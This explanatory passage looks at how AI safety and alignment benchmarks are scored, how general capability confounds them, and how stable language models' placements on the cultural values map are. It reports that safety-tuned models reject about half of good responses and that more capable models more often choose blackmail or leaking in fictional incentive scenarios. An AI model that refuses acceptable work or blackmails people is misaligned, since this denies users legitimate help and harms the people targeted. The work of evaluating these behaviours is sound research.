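The researchers fine-tuned a copy of TrinityX, a general-purpose model, on safety data alone. On safety prompts, Coverage rose from 84.8% for the original to 97.6% for the copy, but the False Failure Rate also rose, from 15.8% to 56.1%. On prompts where safety and values both mattered, Coverage rose from 82.1% to 95.0% and the False Failure Rate rose from 18.3% to 54.3%.

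The table gives results for the whole misaligned part of the dataset and for a hypothetical system that flags everything. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Coverage | False Failure Rate | Simple average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrinityX | 81.1% | 18.1% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| TrinityX, tuned for safety | 92.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 68.1% | 18.2% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
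| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

(The simple average is of Coverage and 1 minus the False Failure Rate. The published Alignment Scores differ from these harmonic means by less than a point.)

Coverage alone would put the safety-tuned model well ahead of the original, even when averaged over safety, values and culture (92% versus 80%). But the tuned model's average False Failure Rate is also higher, at 48% compared with 20% for the original.

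The harmonic mean shows that the tuned model has a problem but doesn't identify it. A model with a Coverage of 65% and a False Failure Rate of 35% would also score 65, but its developer would need to fix different things, because the tuned model rejects half of the good responses while this one lets about a third of the bad ones through.

The figures are hard to interpret as measures of the models' behaviour. Coverage and False Failure Rate make sense for a checker that sorts existing responses into good and bad. Here, the models write new responses, and the formulas compare the verdict on each one with a label assigned when the dataset was built. A model could therefore raise its Coverage by writing worse answers to the prompts labelled misaligned. The team's companion paper, *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026), reports a similar pattern on another dataset, with Coverage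 of up to 97% and False Failure Rates above 50% for safety-tuned models, but it uses the same kind of measure. The benchmark is more useful for showing how a composite can hide a trade-off than for estimating the size of that trade-off.

### Capability as a common cause

Tests of unrelated traits can correlate because they all depend on general capability. A more capable model may be better at understanding a question about ethics, noticing that a passage doesn't contain the answer, and following a complicated rule. Suppose ten safety tests each correlate at .70 with capability and have nothing else in common. Any two will correlate at .70 × .70 = .49, which gives an alpha of .91. Among equally capable models, the correlations would disappear and alpha would be 0.

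*Safetywashing* (2024) made it widely known that scores on safety tests can reflect general capability. The study correlated models' safety scores with a general capabilities component, which explained around 70% of the variation in models' performance across benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only making a model more capable.

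Later work has found that the link depends on the test. When Desai and colleagues compared 53 models, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. In a typical item from BBQ, one of the bias tests, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy did correlate more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

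The link with capability can also depend on how researchers score a single test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, in which a model labels records of AI agents at work as unsafe or harmless. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of record equally, correlated at .71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records labelled correctly correlated with MMLU at only .16.

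Greater capability can even lower a model's score. In the same study, more capable models tended to make fewer safe choices in fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information (r = −.44). On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, a weak model could look safe because it attempted the task but failed to complete it.

Wang and colleagues' results also show that averaging two safety tests can hide large differences between models. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, .89, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records. GPT-4o-mini scored .31 on AgentHarm and recognised 61%. Both models average about .46. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

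Petrova and Burden tried to measure how much of their general factor was capability. They reported an alpha of .978 for the 37 behaviours and took it as a sign that the behaviours "reliably measure a common construct". They also had better evidence than alpha for a single factor. The average correlation between behaviours was .54, the first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%, and parallel analysis supported one factor. With just 24 models, though, even random scores can produce an eigenvalue accounting for 14% of the variance, so parallel analysis could easily miss a moderate second factor.

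Among the 19 models with a score on an index of general capability, the general factor correlated at .72 with that index, so the two share about half their variance. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, holding capability constant would lower the average correlation between behaviours from .54 to about .36, but alpha would still be .95.

Capability probably doesn't explain all of the correlation between the behaviours, but the rest need not come from a single alignment trait. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored all the behaviours, so a halo effect could add to the factor. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the behaviours may also correlate because developers train for several of them in similar ways. To separate these explanations, a developer could train a model on one behaviour and see whether the others improve.

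### A position on a cultural map

Some composites produce a position instead of a total. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map places countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Each country's position comes from ten survey questions on subjects such as religion, trust and abortion. Researchers have also placed language models on the map by asking them the same questions, and concluded that the models' values resemble those of Western countries.

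Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether the answers were stable enough to support such conclusions. They gave 12 models the ten questions with 30 different system prompts, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one prompt with ten random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models

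where each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that the model's own answers vary more than the models differ from each other. This happened in 49 of the 117 cases where the models gave enough answers. Adding the two kinds of noise makes the ratio somewhat strict, since independent sources of noise partly cancel out.

A model's position alone doesn't show which of its answers are unstable or how much the position would change with a different prompt. The median ratio was 0 for an index of autonomy and 1.38 for whether abortion is justifiable, yet both are used to calculate the same two coordinates. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

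A summary for each question can also hide problems. The question about homosexuality had a fairly low median ratio of .57, partly because several models always gave the highest answer. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of the 29 alternative prompts. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer this question and the one about abortion, so the researchers could not place it on the map. Treating those refusals as perfectly stable answers would have made the model look reliable on both questions.

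Nguyen and Ahmad recommend publishing each question's ratio beside the position, and not drawing cultural conclusions from questions with a ratio above 1. Developers could apply the first recommendation to alignment scores by printing each test's result and its variation across prompts next to the total. The second needs more care if a developer recalculates the total without the unstable parts. In this study, that would remove a median of four questions per model, and the questions removed would differ between models. Two models' positions would then be based on different questions, so the distance between them would no longer have a clear meaning.
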